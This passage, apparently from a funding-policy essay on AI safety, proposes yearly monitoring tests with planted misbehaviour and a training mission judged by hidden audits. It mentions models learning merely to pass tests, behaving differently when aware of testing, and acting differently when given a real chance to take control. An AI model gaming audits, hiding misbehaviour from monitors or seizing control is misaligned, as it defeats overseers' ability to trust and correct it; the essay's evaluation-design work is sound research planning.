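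The evaluator would repeat the monitoring test every year on the newest models. If no monitor caught 90 per cent of the planted cases in either of the first two rounds, the funder should end the mission, because the models would be changing faster than the monitoring methods. The test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the evaluator thought to plant, and a model that became misaligned by accident might look quite different inside. An alarm is also useful only if somebody has the authority to switch the system off.

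Kutasov and colleagues' work suggests a training mission. Its goal would be a published method that, by the end of 2028, cuts misbehaviour to a tenth of its usual rate in models from at least three companies. The goal includes several companies because the researchers warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's systems. The evaluator would write a new audit after each round of training and discard it after use, so that nobody could train on it. Where possible, the evaluator would also repeat the audit while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The funder should stop the mission if, in two successive rounds, the improvement on the hidden audit is less than half the improvement on the companies' own tests, since that would mean the models were mostly learning to pass tests.

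The training mission comes closest to the original goal, but it would still leave the problem of Carlsmith's dangerous inputs unsolved. A model might pass every audit and behave differently when it had a real chance to take control, and people may be unable to write a good audit for a system much more capable than they are. Questions like these have no test yet, so a funder should support them through ordinary grants with no deadline. The same applies to fully explaining neural networks, now that two of the largest teams working on it have moved to more practical problems.
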